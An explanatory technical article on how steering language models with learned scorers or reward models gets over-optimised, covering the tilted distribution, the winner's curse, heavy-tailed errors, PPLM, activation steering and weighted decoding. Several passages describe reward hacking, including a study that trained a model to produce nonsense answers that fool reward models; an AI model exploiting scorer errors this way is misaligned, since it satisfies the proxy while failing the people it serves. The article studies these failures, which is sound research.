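# Over-optimisation of reward models and energy functions in controlled text generation

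## How a learned scorer steers text, and why it can be gamed

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to write text with a chosen property, such as a positive tone, a given topic or freedom from insults, without retraining it. The base model, an ordinary language model, supplies fluent text. The attribute scorer, a second learned model that is often much smaller, scores how strongly a text shows the property. While the base model writes, a decoding procedure (the algorithm that turns the model's predictions into words) favours text with a high score. This is attractive because training a small scorer takes less computation than retraining the base model. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered a base model of 345 million parameters with a sentiment classifier of about a thousand parameters. A scorer can also be a reward model,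 which developers train on people's choices between pairs of texts so that its score predicts which text a person would prefer.

The user wants true quality, meaning text that a careful reader would call both good and on target, but the scorer's number is only a proxy for it. The two often rise together at first. Past some point, the score may keep rising while the text becomes repetitive or garbled, or loses its content. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, called this overoptimization and treated it as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

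### From the next token to a tilted distribution

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding procedure picks one, either at random in proportion to those probabilities or by taking the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the steps, in the standard form that *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) sets out:

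p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Control calls for a different distribution, p(x | a): the probability of text x given that it has attribute a. Bayes' rule supplies it from parts that already exist:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The base model gives p(x), and a classifier estimates p(a | x), the probability that a given text has the attribute. Suppose the base model can finish a restaurant review in only two ways, with a flat ending (probability 0.9) or an enthusiastic one (probability 0.1), and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 of being positive. The products are 0.18 and 0.09, which become 0.67 and 0.33 when rescaled to add up to one. The enthusiastic ending's probability therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.33, but it is still less likely than the flat one.

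Users often want a harder push than that, and most methods therefore add a dial. The general form is

p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z

where r(x) is the proxy score, λ is the control strength, and Z is the sum over all possible texts that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted distribution. Setting λ to 0 gives back the base model. Setting r(x) = log p(a | x) and λ = 1 gives Bayes' rule. At λ = 3 the enthusiastic ending in the example takes 91% of the probability. The units of r matter here: doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a control strength of 5 with one scorer says little about a control strength of 5 with another. (Notation also varies. Several authors divide the score by a "temperature" instead of multiplying it by a strength, and a low temperature then means strong control.)

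Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of belief. The base model is the prior, the exponentiated score is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. The same formula also solves an optimisation problem. Let q be any way of distributing probability over texts, and measure its distance from the base model by the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence),

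D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. Now look for the q with the highest average score after subtracting D(q ‖ p)/λ as a charge for moving away. Substituting the definitions turns that objective into (log Z − D(q ‖ p_λ))/λ. Since a divergence is never negative, and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, the best q is exactly p_λ. Control strength is therefore the exchange rate between score and distance from the base model.

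Without a penalty for moving away from the original language model, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring text, or to a handful that tie. Korbak and colleagues called this distribution collapse and pointed to loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code systems trained to maximise a reward. They stressed that even a perfect scorer would produce collapse, because the objective does not reward variety. A steered model's repetition of the same sentence therefore does not prove that its scorer is wrong.

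Much of the literature states all this in terms of energy, a word borrowed from physics, where low-energy states are the probable ones. Taking the logarithm of the tilted distribution and reversing the sign gives

E(x) = −log p(x) − λ r(x), with p_λ(x) ∝ exp(−E(x))

and nothing else changes. The first term is a penalty for text the base model finds improbable, the second a penalty for text the scorer rates low. Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, describes the usual recipe as a weighted sum of such penalties, in which a sentiment classifier contributes −log p(+ | x) and further terms can keep the output close to a source text. Adding energies works as a logical "and": text has low energy only if every term is low. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, attach a condition to this that will matter throughout,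 namely that each component must be accurate where the combination places its probability. A scorer can be excellent on ordinary text and still fail the condition.

Exact sampling from the tilted distribution is infeasible because choosing the next token correctly requires knowing how well every possible continuation of every candidate token would score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that the number of continuations grows exponentially with the length still to write; with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens to go, there are about 10⁹⁴. Dai and Du write the exact rule as the base model's probability for a token multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the average of exp(λr) over the base model's completions after the token is added, divided by the same average before it is added. Practical methods either estimate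 this ratio with less computation or avoid it by working on whole texts. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that bad output can then have two different causes: the target distribution favours the wrong texts, or the procedure approximates a sound target badly.

### Measuring what steering does

The most common automatic measure of fluency is perplexity. A language model reads the finished text, and the formula averages how improbable it found each token:

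perplexity = 2^( −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Ou describes perplexity as the average number of tokens the model is uncertain between at each step. If every token had probability 1/40, perplexity would be 40. Dathathri and colleagues measured roughly that value for unsteered text, using a different language model from the one that generated it.

Low perplexity does not guarantee good text, because repetitive text is predictable and therefore scores well. Researchers therefore also count distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens). They divide the number of different n-grams by the length of the text, so "very good very good" gets 0.5 for single words. One measure can improve while the other worsens. When Dathathri and colleagues steered text towards a topic by directly reweighting each next token, perplexity fell from about 40 to 32, an apparent improvement, but the distinct-word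 score fell from 0.37 to 0.29.

The score from the scorer that steered the text is poor evidence that the text has the intended attribute. A held-out scorer, trained separately and not used in decoding, gives a better check. Dathathri and colleagues steered sentiment with one classifier and tested the output with a second, trained on a different dataset. The ranking of methods stayed roughly the same, with smaller gaps between them. Both classifiers were trained on film reviews, though, and scorers with similar training can share mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

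Human ratings remain the reference measure of quality. In the same study, three annotators rated each sample's fluency from 1 to 5 and compared pairs of samples for topic or sentiment without knowing which method had produced each one. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its "gold" score as the true quality. This made thousands of measurements possible, but it assumes that the gold score is accurate.

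KL divergence measures how far steering has moved the output from the base model's distribution, but not whether the output has improved. If steering removes texts that make up half of the base model's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. KL divergence works well for comparing runs of a single method. Gao and colleagues found it misleading for comparing different methods, because reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, needed far more divergence than choosing the best of many samples did, both to improve the output and to over-optimise it. A model can also drift in ways unrelated to the score, which raises the divergence without changing proxy or true quality.

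### Why optimisation finds the scorer's mistakes

A scorer learns from a finite set of examples, mostly ordinary text, and its errors on similar text may be small and rare. But optimisation changes which texts the scorer evaluates. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that length is good without limit. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training set, where the rule no longer holds. They call this the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

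Reward models can also fail in much cruder ways than favouring long answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model rated above the ordinary answer and a second rated very low. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading reward models of the day, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the high-scoring answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. No human annotator would have preferred these answers, but annotators would rarely have seen one to reject, so the reward models would have had few examples from which to learn to score them low. Dathathri and colleagues had already warned in 2019 that following a classifier's gradients unchecked quickly leads to such "fooling examples".

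Selection alone creates a bias, even when none of the text is strange. Khalaf and colleagues identify this bias with the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders each estimate what an item is worth, some too high and some too low, and the highest bid wins. The winner is therefore likely to have overestimated, even if the bidders are right on average. In the same way, the text with the highest proxy score among many is likely to be one that the scorer overrated. So the result depends mainly on how the scorer behaves at high scores. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculate that when a procedure keeps the best of 64 samples, about half of its choices come from the top 1% of scores. Standard tests of reward models average over the whole range, most of which the procedure almost never uses.

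Some errors do no harm. If a scorer rates every text two points too high, it is badly calibrated but still ranks the texts by true quality, so selecting by rank is unaffected, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. The constant also cancels against Z in the tilted distribution. Errors matter when they are larger on the texts that optimisation favours.

### Random noise and blind spots

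Two artificial scorers make the difference concrete. The first is noisy. Its score is true quality plus an independent random error; both follow the Gaussian bell curve, and the error varies exactly as much as quality does. Gao and colleagues derive what to expect: the share of a score's excess over the average that reflects true quality is

Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

Here, a text's expected true quality rises by half a point for each point of score, so a text that scores three points above average is expected to be one and a half points better than average. The gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score, but optimising harder for this score never lowers expected true quality.

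Suppose one sample in 1,000 is worthless, but the second scorer rates it above everything else. If we draw n samples and keep the one with the highest score, we get a worthless text whenever the n samples include one, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table shows both cases. Its last column combines them in a single scorer, with quality measured in standard deviations from the average and the worthless text set at −4.

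| Samples drawn | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's true quality, noise only | Chance of picking a blind-spot text | Average true quality, noise and blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.04 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 63% | −1.69 |

With the blind spot, drawing more samples first raises true quality and then lowers it below that of a single random sample, while the proxy score climbs throughout. Increasing the control strength can do the same damage. If the faulty texts make up a thousandth of the base model's output and score 5 points above all other texts, which are tied, they take 13% of the probability in the tilted distribution at λ = 1 and 96% at λ = 2.

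A fault of this kind is very hard to detect in advance. A test of the scorer on 1,000 ordinary texts misses it 37% of the time, and when the test does include one faulty text, measured accuracy drops by only a tenth of a percentage point. Gui and colleagues prove in general that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the expected result by at most the full range of quality times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, so it stays practically invisible until n approaches 1/δ. A scorer that behaves well over 256 samples may therefore still fail over 10,000.

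If the scorer's errors were independent Gaussian noise, true quality would always rise with the proxy score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it eventually fell, so there had to be another kind of error, and they expected it to be mainly failures outside the scorer's training data. For choosing the best of n samples and related methods, Khalaf and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. A scorer could therefore be so poor that choosing between just two samples already lowers true quality.

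### Errors with heavy tails

Random errors are harmless in the Gaussian example partly because huge Gaussian errors are so rare. They are more common when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with a heavy-tailed error, a steered model can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, with true quality no better than the base model's.

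A steered model can raise its average score substantially while barely departing from the base model. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so that one text in 10¹² scores above a million. A steered model that produces such a text once in 100,000 tries raises its average score by at least 10, yet its KL divergence from the base model is below 0.0002. A penalty on divergence barely discourages this change, and the gain comes entirely from rare scoring errors. Kwa and colleagues show that selecting texts by score can fail too. If a procedure accepts only texts above some threshold, and the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than quality does, raising the threshold brings the average quality of accepted texts back to that of unselected ones. If instead the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the divergence penalty lets true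 quality grow without bound.

Gui and colleagues explain why the effect of selecting for high scores depends on the tail of the error distribution. A very high score can come from a very good text or a very large scoring error. Under Gaussian noise, each extra point of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before, so an extreme score is more likely to come from a good text, and quality approaches its maximum. Under Laplace noise, whose tails fall off exponentially, each extra point reduces the probability by the same factor, and quality levels off at a plateau. Under heavy tails, an extra point of error barely reduces the probability, and an extreme score carries no information about the text. In their simulations of up to 512 samples, quality visibly declined in every case with the heaviest tails. With a milder heavy tail, quality was still improving at 512 samples,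 although in theory it must eventually decline too.

Gaussian noise is no longer safe if the errors are larger on bad texts than on good ones. The top scores then go mostly to bad texts whose errors happened to raise their scores, and selection can be worse than choosing at random. One simulated scorer that failed in this way had a rank accuracy of 83%, which would not look alarming on a benchmark.

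Evidence on real scorers is mixed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of sampled texts and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the paper's reassuring theorems also assume independence, which probably does not hold in practice. Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation.

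Those samples came from models writing normally, and a steering method that searches more aggressively will reach other texts. Kwa and colleagues ran one such search, optimising token sequences directly against the larger reward model, but reached only modest scores at an enormous KL divergence. This result is compatible with the success rate of Bukharin and colleagues because the two searches had different goals. Kwa and colleagues were looking for extreme scores, while Bukharin and colleagues needed only bad answers that scored above ordinary ones. A scorer can rate many bad answers that highly even if its scores have light tails.

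## Steering with classifier gradients: Plug and Play Language Models

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), which Dathathri and colleagues introduced in 2019, raises the attribute score by following its gradient. The gradient gives, for each number inside the model, the rate at which the score would rise if that number grew slightly. Changing every number in proportion to its rate raises the score more than any other small change of the same size. This works equally well whether the score rises because the text is improving or because the scorer is making a mistake.

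### One generation step

PPLM leaves the base model's weights unchanged and edits the model's stored record of the text so far. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models, computes two lists of numbers for each token at every layer, a "key" and a "value", and keeps them in memory. When the model predicts the next token, how well the current position matches an earlier token's key determines how much of that token's value enters the calculation. Earlier text influences later tokens only through these keys and values, so editing them can change everything that follows. The version of GPT-2 in the study keeps about 49,000 such numbers for each token.

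To generate one token, PPLM works as follows:

1. A forward pass through the base model gives the next-token probabilities, and the attribute scorer computes log p(a | x) from the result.
2. A backward pass computes g, the gradient of log p(a | x) with respect to the stored keys and values H.
3. The procedure adds α g / ‖g‖^γ to a running correction ΔH, which starts at zero. Here α is the step size. With γ = 1, each update has length α, however steep the slope.
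4. The procedure repeats these three steps until it has made between 3 and 10 updates.
5. A last forward pass, using H + ΔH, gives a new next-token distribution, and the program samples from its ten likeliest tokens.

The step size and the number of updates set the control strength. Reversing the gradient steers away from an attribute, and Plug and Play Language Models uses this with a toxicity classifier to detoxify text.

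Dathathri and colleagues used two kinds of scorer. For topics, they wrote a list of words, such as "experiment" and "laboratory" for science, and the score was the logarithm of the total next-token probability of the listed words. For sentiment, they trained a one-layer classifier on the average of the base model's internal representations of a text. The classifier's input has to include the next token, but sampling a token is a discrete choice and has no gradient. PPLM therefore feeds in a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. This blend corresponds to no actual word, so the classifier scores a kind of input that was absent from its training. PPLM also scores only one token ahead, whereas some later methods apply gradients to a whole draft at once.

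### Why unchecked gradients produce fooling text

The "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" that Dathathri and colleagues warned about appear as the text moves into regions that the base model finds improbable. The comparison comes from image recognition. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had shown that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Two years later Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced images that people could not recognise as anything but that classifiers labelled with high confidence. (Yosinski was also one of the senior authors of the PPLM paper.)

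A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, shows how this can happen. If it rates a text 50% likely to be positive, moving every input by 0.05 in the direction of its weight raises the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 and the probability to 99.3%. If the same small changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the probability would typically move only about four percentage points in either direction. Ordinary variation between texts looks more like the random case, so the training data hardly constrain how the classifier responds to coordinated changes. PPLM's gradient updates are coordinated in this way, and they can change tens of thousands of numbers per token.

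Gradient updates can put the model into internal states that no ordinary text would produce, and its predictions from those states may be poor even if the classifier's score is high. Selecting among samples avoids this problem because every candidate is text that the base model generated.

### Three safeguards

PPLM's first defence is to combine the attribute score in each update with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions, multiplied by 0.01. This small coefficient corresponds to a control strength of 100 in the tilted distribution, at which a token that the classifier rates 0.9 would gain a factor of more than 10²⁵ over one that it rates 0.5. PPLM stays far from that optimum because it stops after a few short steps, and stopping early probably does more for fluency than the penalty does.

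After the updates, PPLM also averages the steered distribution p̃ with the base model's distribution p:

p_final ∝ p̃^w · p^(1−w)

This is a geometric mean, and Dathathri and colleagues found that values of w between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. It can be rewritten as p · (p̃/p)^w, which is again a tilted distribution, but with 5 to 20% less steering. This kind of fusion makes a bad token less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose steering has raised a token's probability from one in a million to one half, and a single other token has the rest. Averaging at w = 0.9 still leaves the improbable token with a probability of 20%, and averaging at w = 0.8 leaves it with 6%.

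PPLM applies its last safeguard to finished passages. It generates ten, computes the share of distinct one-, two- and three-word sequences in each, and discards a passage if the average of these shares is below a threshold (0.85 for topics, 0.9 for sentiment). From the rest, it keeps the passage with the best attribute score, or the best three in the topic experiments. This filter removes repetitive passages but not nonsense that uses varied words.

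The published experiments never switched off the divergence penalty or the averaging, so they do not measure how bad unchecked steering would be. *Plug and Play with Prompts* (2024), which describes a related method, gives some idea. It used a classifier to tune an artificial prompt (a set of numbers placed before the text), with a fluency term that kept the prompted model's predictions close to the unprompted model's. Without that term, perplexity "skyrockets".

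### What the ablation found

Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants: the base model sampled once, the base model with ranking and the repetition filter, gradient steering sampled once, and gradient steering with ranking and the filter. For sentiment, they used 15 openings, such as "The potato" and "The country", and two target sentiments, with three samples of each combination, giving 90 texts per variant. For topics, they used 20 openings and seven word lists, again with three samples of each combination, giving 420 texts per variant.

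In the pairwise comparisons, three judges could each choose one text, "both" or "neither", and the majority answer was used. The accuracy figures below therefore depend partly on what each text was compared with.

| Variant | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment fluency (1–5) | Sentiment perplexity | Topic accuracy | Topic fluency (1–5) | Topic perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 |
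| Base model, ranked | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 |
| Gradients | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 |
| Gradients, ranked | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 |

On sentiment, gradients alone doubled accuracy but lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. Ranking ordinary samples raised accuracy slightly more without lowering fluency. For negative text, gradients raised accuracy only from 34.8% to 37.8%, while fluency fell from 3.67 to 2.84. For positive text, which the base model rarely wrote from these openings, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 41.5%, and fluency fell by about as much.

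Perplexity was almost the same with gradients (41.8) as without (42.1), although people found the steered text much worse. The diversity scores do not explain this discrepancy, since they fall in the pooled results but rise in the breakdown by sentiment.

Combining gradients with ranking gave by far the best accuracy and recovered half a point of fluency. The filter and the ranking were applied together, so it is impossible to tell from the experiment which of them helped. But the ranking used the same classifier as the gradients, so if most of the high-scoring samples had been text that fooled the classifier, choosing the highest scorer should have made fluency worse.

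The topic task looks much safer, with a fluency loss of only 0.21 from gradients alone. This is partly because the topic experiments steered less strongly. They used 3 updates of size 0.01, compared with 10 of size 0.03 for sentiment, and edited the keys and values of only the last five tokens. The averaging also kept topic text closer to the base model, with w at 0.9 or 0.8 compared with 0.95 for sentiment. The gap therefore does not show that word lists are inherently safer scorers than classifiers. Results also varied by topic. Steering towards military subjects left fluency intact (3.61 before, 3.67 after) but put only 18.9% of texts on topic, while steering towards religion put 56.9% on topic and lowered fluency from 3.66 to 3.20.

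Ranking helped far less with topics than with sentiment because the base model seldom generates text on a given topic by chance, and ranking can only choose among existing samples. This limitation is the main argument for steering with gradients.

### A classifier satisfied and readers not

Dathathri and colleagues' baselines included a GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues had tuned with reinforcement learning to write positive text. The held-out sentiment classifier rated 77.8% of this model's texts positive, but human judges rated 13.3% positive.

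Some of that gap comes from how the scores were produced. The classifier had to choose between positive and negative, so even the unsteered model scored 52.2% on it, whereas people could answer "neither". The paper's appendix also gives the human figure as 26.7%, double the figure in the main table, perhaps because the table averaged in a zero for negative text, which the tuned model was never meant to write. Even so, PPLM with ranking scored 78.8% on the classifier, almost the same as the tuned model, while people gave PPLM 84.4% in the head-to-head comparison on positive text, more than 50 points above the tuned model. Perplexity did indicate a problem in this case, since the tuned model's was 217, about five times the base model's.

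### What large steps do

The appendix to the PPLM paper shows continuations of one opening, "The potato", steered towards science at nine step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.1. At 0.01 the text is about research into the health effects of potatoes. At 0.04 it is still grammatical, but the physics is gibberish. At 0.05 the text breaks down after one sentence, repeating the word "experiment", and at 0.1 it does so within a few words.

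"Experiment" is on the science list, so the loop scores very well. The score depends only on how probable the listed words are at the next position, so repeating a word does not lower it. The safeguards probably weaken as the loop continues, because they compare the steered model with the base model given the text so far. Once a text has repeated a word many times, the base model also assigns that word a higher probability.

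Dathathri and colleagues had two remedies: using a smaller step size or stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens. In their examples, stopping early turned loops into readable passages that stayed on topic. They also scaled down the updates when a listed word was unlikely, because they wanted such a word to appear at least once, not at every position.

These are single samples, and the threshold is not sharp, since some passages looped at 0.03 and others did not. But the usable range can be narrow. For odd pairings, such as a potato and religion, the researchers had to raise the step size to 0.02 or 0.03 to get enough control. One of the samples they offered as fluent, about a pizza restaurant and outer space, ends by repeating the word "space".

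Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, tested the limits more systematically on a chatbot trained on Reddit conversations. Fluency broke down when the step size and the number of updates both passed a threshold, and the range of settings that gave fluent, on-target replies was smaller for negative replies than for positive ones. At the settings they chose for their main tests, perplexity rose from 39.6 to 45.9, but judges' ratings of how human the replies seemed did not differ significantly. The steering classifier labelled 73.3% of the replies as on target, while an external classifier labelled only 49.5% that way. Some gap was inevitable, because the procedure had also used the steering classifier to pick the best of ten replies.

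PPLM was also slow. Madotto and colleagues measured 148.5 seconds per token on one graphics card, so they trained small add-on modules to imitate its output. The modules were about a thousand times faster and scored higher on both classifiers, but they overused a few stock words such as "horrible" and "terrible", a problem similar to the "experiment" loop but milder.

### The same trade-off in later methods

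Activation steering, which takes less computation than PPLM, is now widely used. Researchers run a model on texts with and without an attribute, average its internal activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction v. They then add αv to the activations as the model generates text. This is closely related to PPLM because the gradient of a linear classifier always points along the same line, so adding a fixed vector amounts to following such a classifier's gradient without recomputing it.

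A linear scorer is easy to push to a near-perfect proxy score. *RAPTOR* (2026) trained linear classifiers on activations and chose the steering strength α to push the classifier's probability up to 0.9999 or down to 0.0001. This worked in every case tested, as the algebra more or less guarantees. The median strength required was between about 4 and 12, depending on the dataset and direction, but the maximum was 249. The paper warns that reaching the target probability does not guarantee good text, and it adds a separate language-model judge that first discards invalid outputs.

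Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens as α grows in a simplified model. Steering in this model multiplies each token's probability by exp(α M(z)) and rescales, where M(z) measures how much likelier token z is in texts with the attribute than in texts without it. This is the tilted distribution applied to a single token. When α is near zero, the increase in loss on ordinary text is proportional to α², so a small α barely raises the loss, and doubling it quadruples the increase. As α grows further, most tokens related to the attribute become likelier and then less likely again, while probability concentrates on the few with the highest M(z).

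For real transformers, the same paper proves that at very large α the next-token distribution stops depending on the prompt. Experiments on eleven language models matched the predicted pattern. At α = 200, steering towards joy put words such as "happiness" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens, whatever the topic. In some cases the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the attribute then faded from the output. In the theorem that steering always does some harm, "harm" means higher loss on ordinary text, which would occur even if the steered text were exactly what the user wanted.

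Direct measurements of quality also show harm. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), activation steering reduced coherence to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting alone, and produced more repetition and non sequiturs. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found a consistent trade-off between the strength of a personality trait and coherence. Coherence broke down sooner when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. Fluency and knowledge scores did not predict the loss of coherence, much as perplexity had not reflected the damage from PPLM in 2019. Steering can also pad replies. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one of three methods lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to 1,000 when steering strongly towards compassion, but the other two did not.

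There is usually a range of steering strengths that improves control with little loss of fluency, and the practical problem is finding where it ends. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. For five of them, the output moved closer to the target while fluency stayed high, until the strength became too great.

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, chose the steering strength by search. Their method, a direct descendant of PPLM, follows the gradient of a small nonlinear classifier. For each target they tried 12 strengths, halving the range each time, and kept the largest at which a language-model judge still rated the text coherent. Several small gradient steps improved control smoothly, but large steps soon drove the overall score to zero. They checked their gains with a held-out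 classifier. In 15 comparisons selected for having the largest differences between two methods on this classifier, a language-model judge agreed with it on the winner in only 10.

Other remedies resemble PPLM's safeguards. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) limits how far activations can move along the steering direction and penalises repetition, on the grounds that strong steering moves activations away from those the model has learned to turn into fluent text.

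The problem persists when a large reward model replaces the small classifier. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested an earlier method, SEA, that uses a reward model's gradients to adjust the scores of candidate tokens throughout a reply. A judge model rated SEA's helpfulness at 7.34, compared with 8.03 for the unsteered model, and Lin and Zhang attributed the lower score to incoherent output. Yet SEA's accuracy on two sets of exam questions was four to six points higher than the unsteered model's, so the gradients carried useful information as well as noise. Lin and Zhang's own method intervenes only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. It inserts one token chosen by the gradient, lets the base model continue unaided, and after several attempts keeps the continuation with the highest reward. The method is more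 stable because the base model writes nearly all of the text, but the final choice still depends on the reward model's score.

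## Reweighting each next token: fluency collapses at high control strength

Steering does not have to touch the base model's internal states. Weighted decoding changes only the model's output, the list of probabilities for the next token. It multiplies each token's probability by an attribute term and rescales the products so that they add up to one:

p_new(xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · p(a | x₁, …, xₜ)^ω

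The attribute term p(a | x₁, …, xₜ) comes from a scorer that reads the text so far with the candidate token added, and the exponent ω is the control strength. The procedure needs no gradients, so it is much faster than PPLM and works with models whose owners release only token probabilities. With ω = 1 and an accurate scorer, sampling token by token gives whole texts exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns them.

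### Three ways to compute the attribute term

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. The training examples are all the prefixes of each labelled text, each given the full text's label. FUDGE can therefore favour tokens that are likely to lead to the attribute later. When steered towards the topic of space, it wrote about a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth, although "ship" was not on its list of space words. The classifier scores only the base model's 200 most likely next tokens, so no other token can appear.

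Yang and Klein kept ω at 1. They noted that raising it would be easy but would depart from Bayes' rule. Control at this setting can be mild. When they steered a Spanish–English translation model towards formal English, the average formality score rose from 0.45 to 0.51, and translation quality improved slightly.

A classifier like this has to run once for every candidate token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided that cost by using a small language model as the scorer. They trained it to write text of either class, for example positive or negative film reviews, depending on a code at the start. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that it gives a text under the two codes, and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

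p(a | x) = p₊(x) / ( p₊(x) + p₋(x) )

Running the small model twice, once per code, computes this term for every token in the vocabulary. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the unsteered model and 3.1 for PPLM. The division also cancels whatever the classes share. For example, a model trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" more likely under both codes, so the word gains little.

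Krause and colleagues departed from Bayes' rule in three ways to get stronger and steadier control. They set ω above 1, divided the log-probabilities by the length of the text, and added a filter that removes tokens with a low attribute term. This filter ranks tokens by attribute, so it can discard a token to which the base model gives a high probability.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, trained two separate language models, an "expert" on text with the wanted attribute and an "anti-expert" on text with the opposite one. They multiplied the base model's probability by the ratio of the two:

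p_new(xₜ) ∝ p(xₜ) · ( p₊(xₜ) / p₋(xₜ) )^α

Unlike GeDi's term, which can never exceed 1, this ratio has no upper limit. DExperts therefore keeps only the base model's most likely tokens, which together hold 90% of the probability, before applying the ratio. A removed token cannot return at any control strength, whereas it could under PPLM's averaging.

### Attribute Collapse

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Air-Decoding* that methods of this kind have a critical control strength, beyond which perplexity climbs steeply while attribute accuracy stays high. They named this Attribute Collapse. In their samples, a collapsed positive text from GeDi repeats "Graceland blues" and contains the non-word "enchantively". A negative text from a version of their method without its repair for the collapse ends by repeating "wasted" over and over.

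They trace the collapse to an imbalance in the attribute term, which gives words that express the attribute much more weight than words needed for grammar. In their example, the next word follows "The painting". The positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and the negative model gives it 0.01, so its attribute term is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.909. For "of", the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.05, so the term is 0.375. The attribute term therefore favours "good" by 2.4 to 1, although "The painting good" is ungrammatical.

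Suppose the base model makes "of" 20 times as likely as "good". At ω = 1, "of" is still about eight times as likely. At ω = 5, the reweighting favours "good" by a factor of (0.909/0.375)⁵, or about 84, which makes "good" about four times as likely as "of". "Good" overtakes "of" at about ω = 3.4.

Part of the problem comes from applying the exponent one token at a time. Suppose the weights are accurate forecasts, so that 91% of texts that continue with "good" and 37.5% of texts that continue with "of" turn out positive, and that a scorer rates every finished text either 1 or 0. Raising 1 or 0 to a power changes nothing, so the exact tilted distribution over whole texts would multiply the odds of "good" over "of" by 2.4 at any control strength, and "of" would remain more likely. Weighted decoding instead raises the forecast itself to the power ω, so at high ω it penalises a token that leaves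 the outcome open almost as heavily as one that rules the attribute out. Korbak and colleagues pointed out that a procedure can produce bad text by approximating a sound target badly, and this seems to be such a case.

Zhong and colleagues' fix, Air-Decoding, replaces each probability p from the two attribute models with −1/ln(p) before computing the attribute term. This keeps the ranking of the tokens but shrinks the relative differences between them. For "good", the probabilities 0.1 and 0.01 become 0.434 and 0.217, and the attribute term falls from 0.909 to 0.667. For "of", the term rises from 0.375 to 0.46. At ω = 5, the attribute term now favours "good" by a factor of about 6.4 instead of 84, so "of" is still about three times as likely as "good", as the base model prefers.

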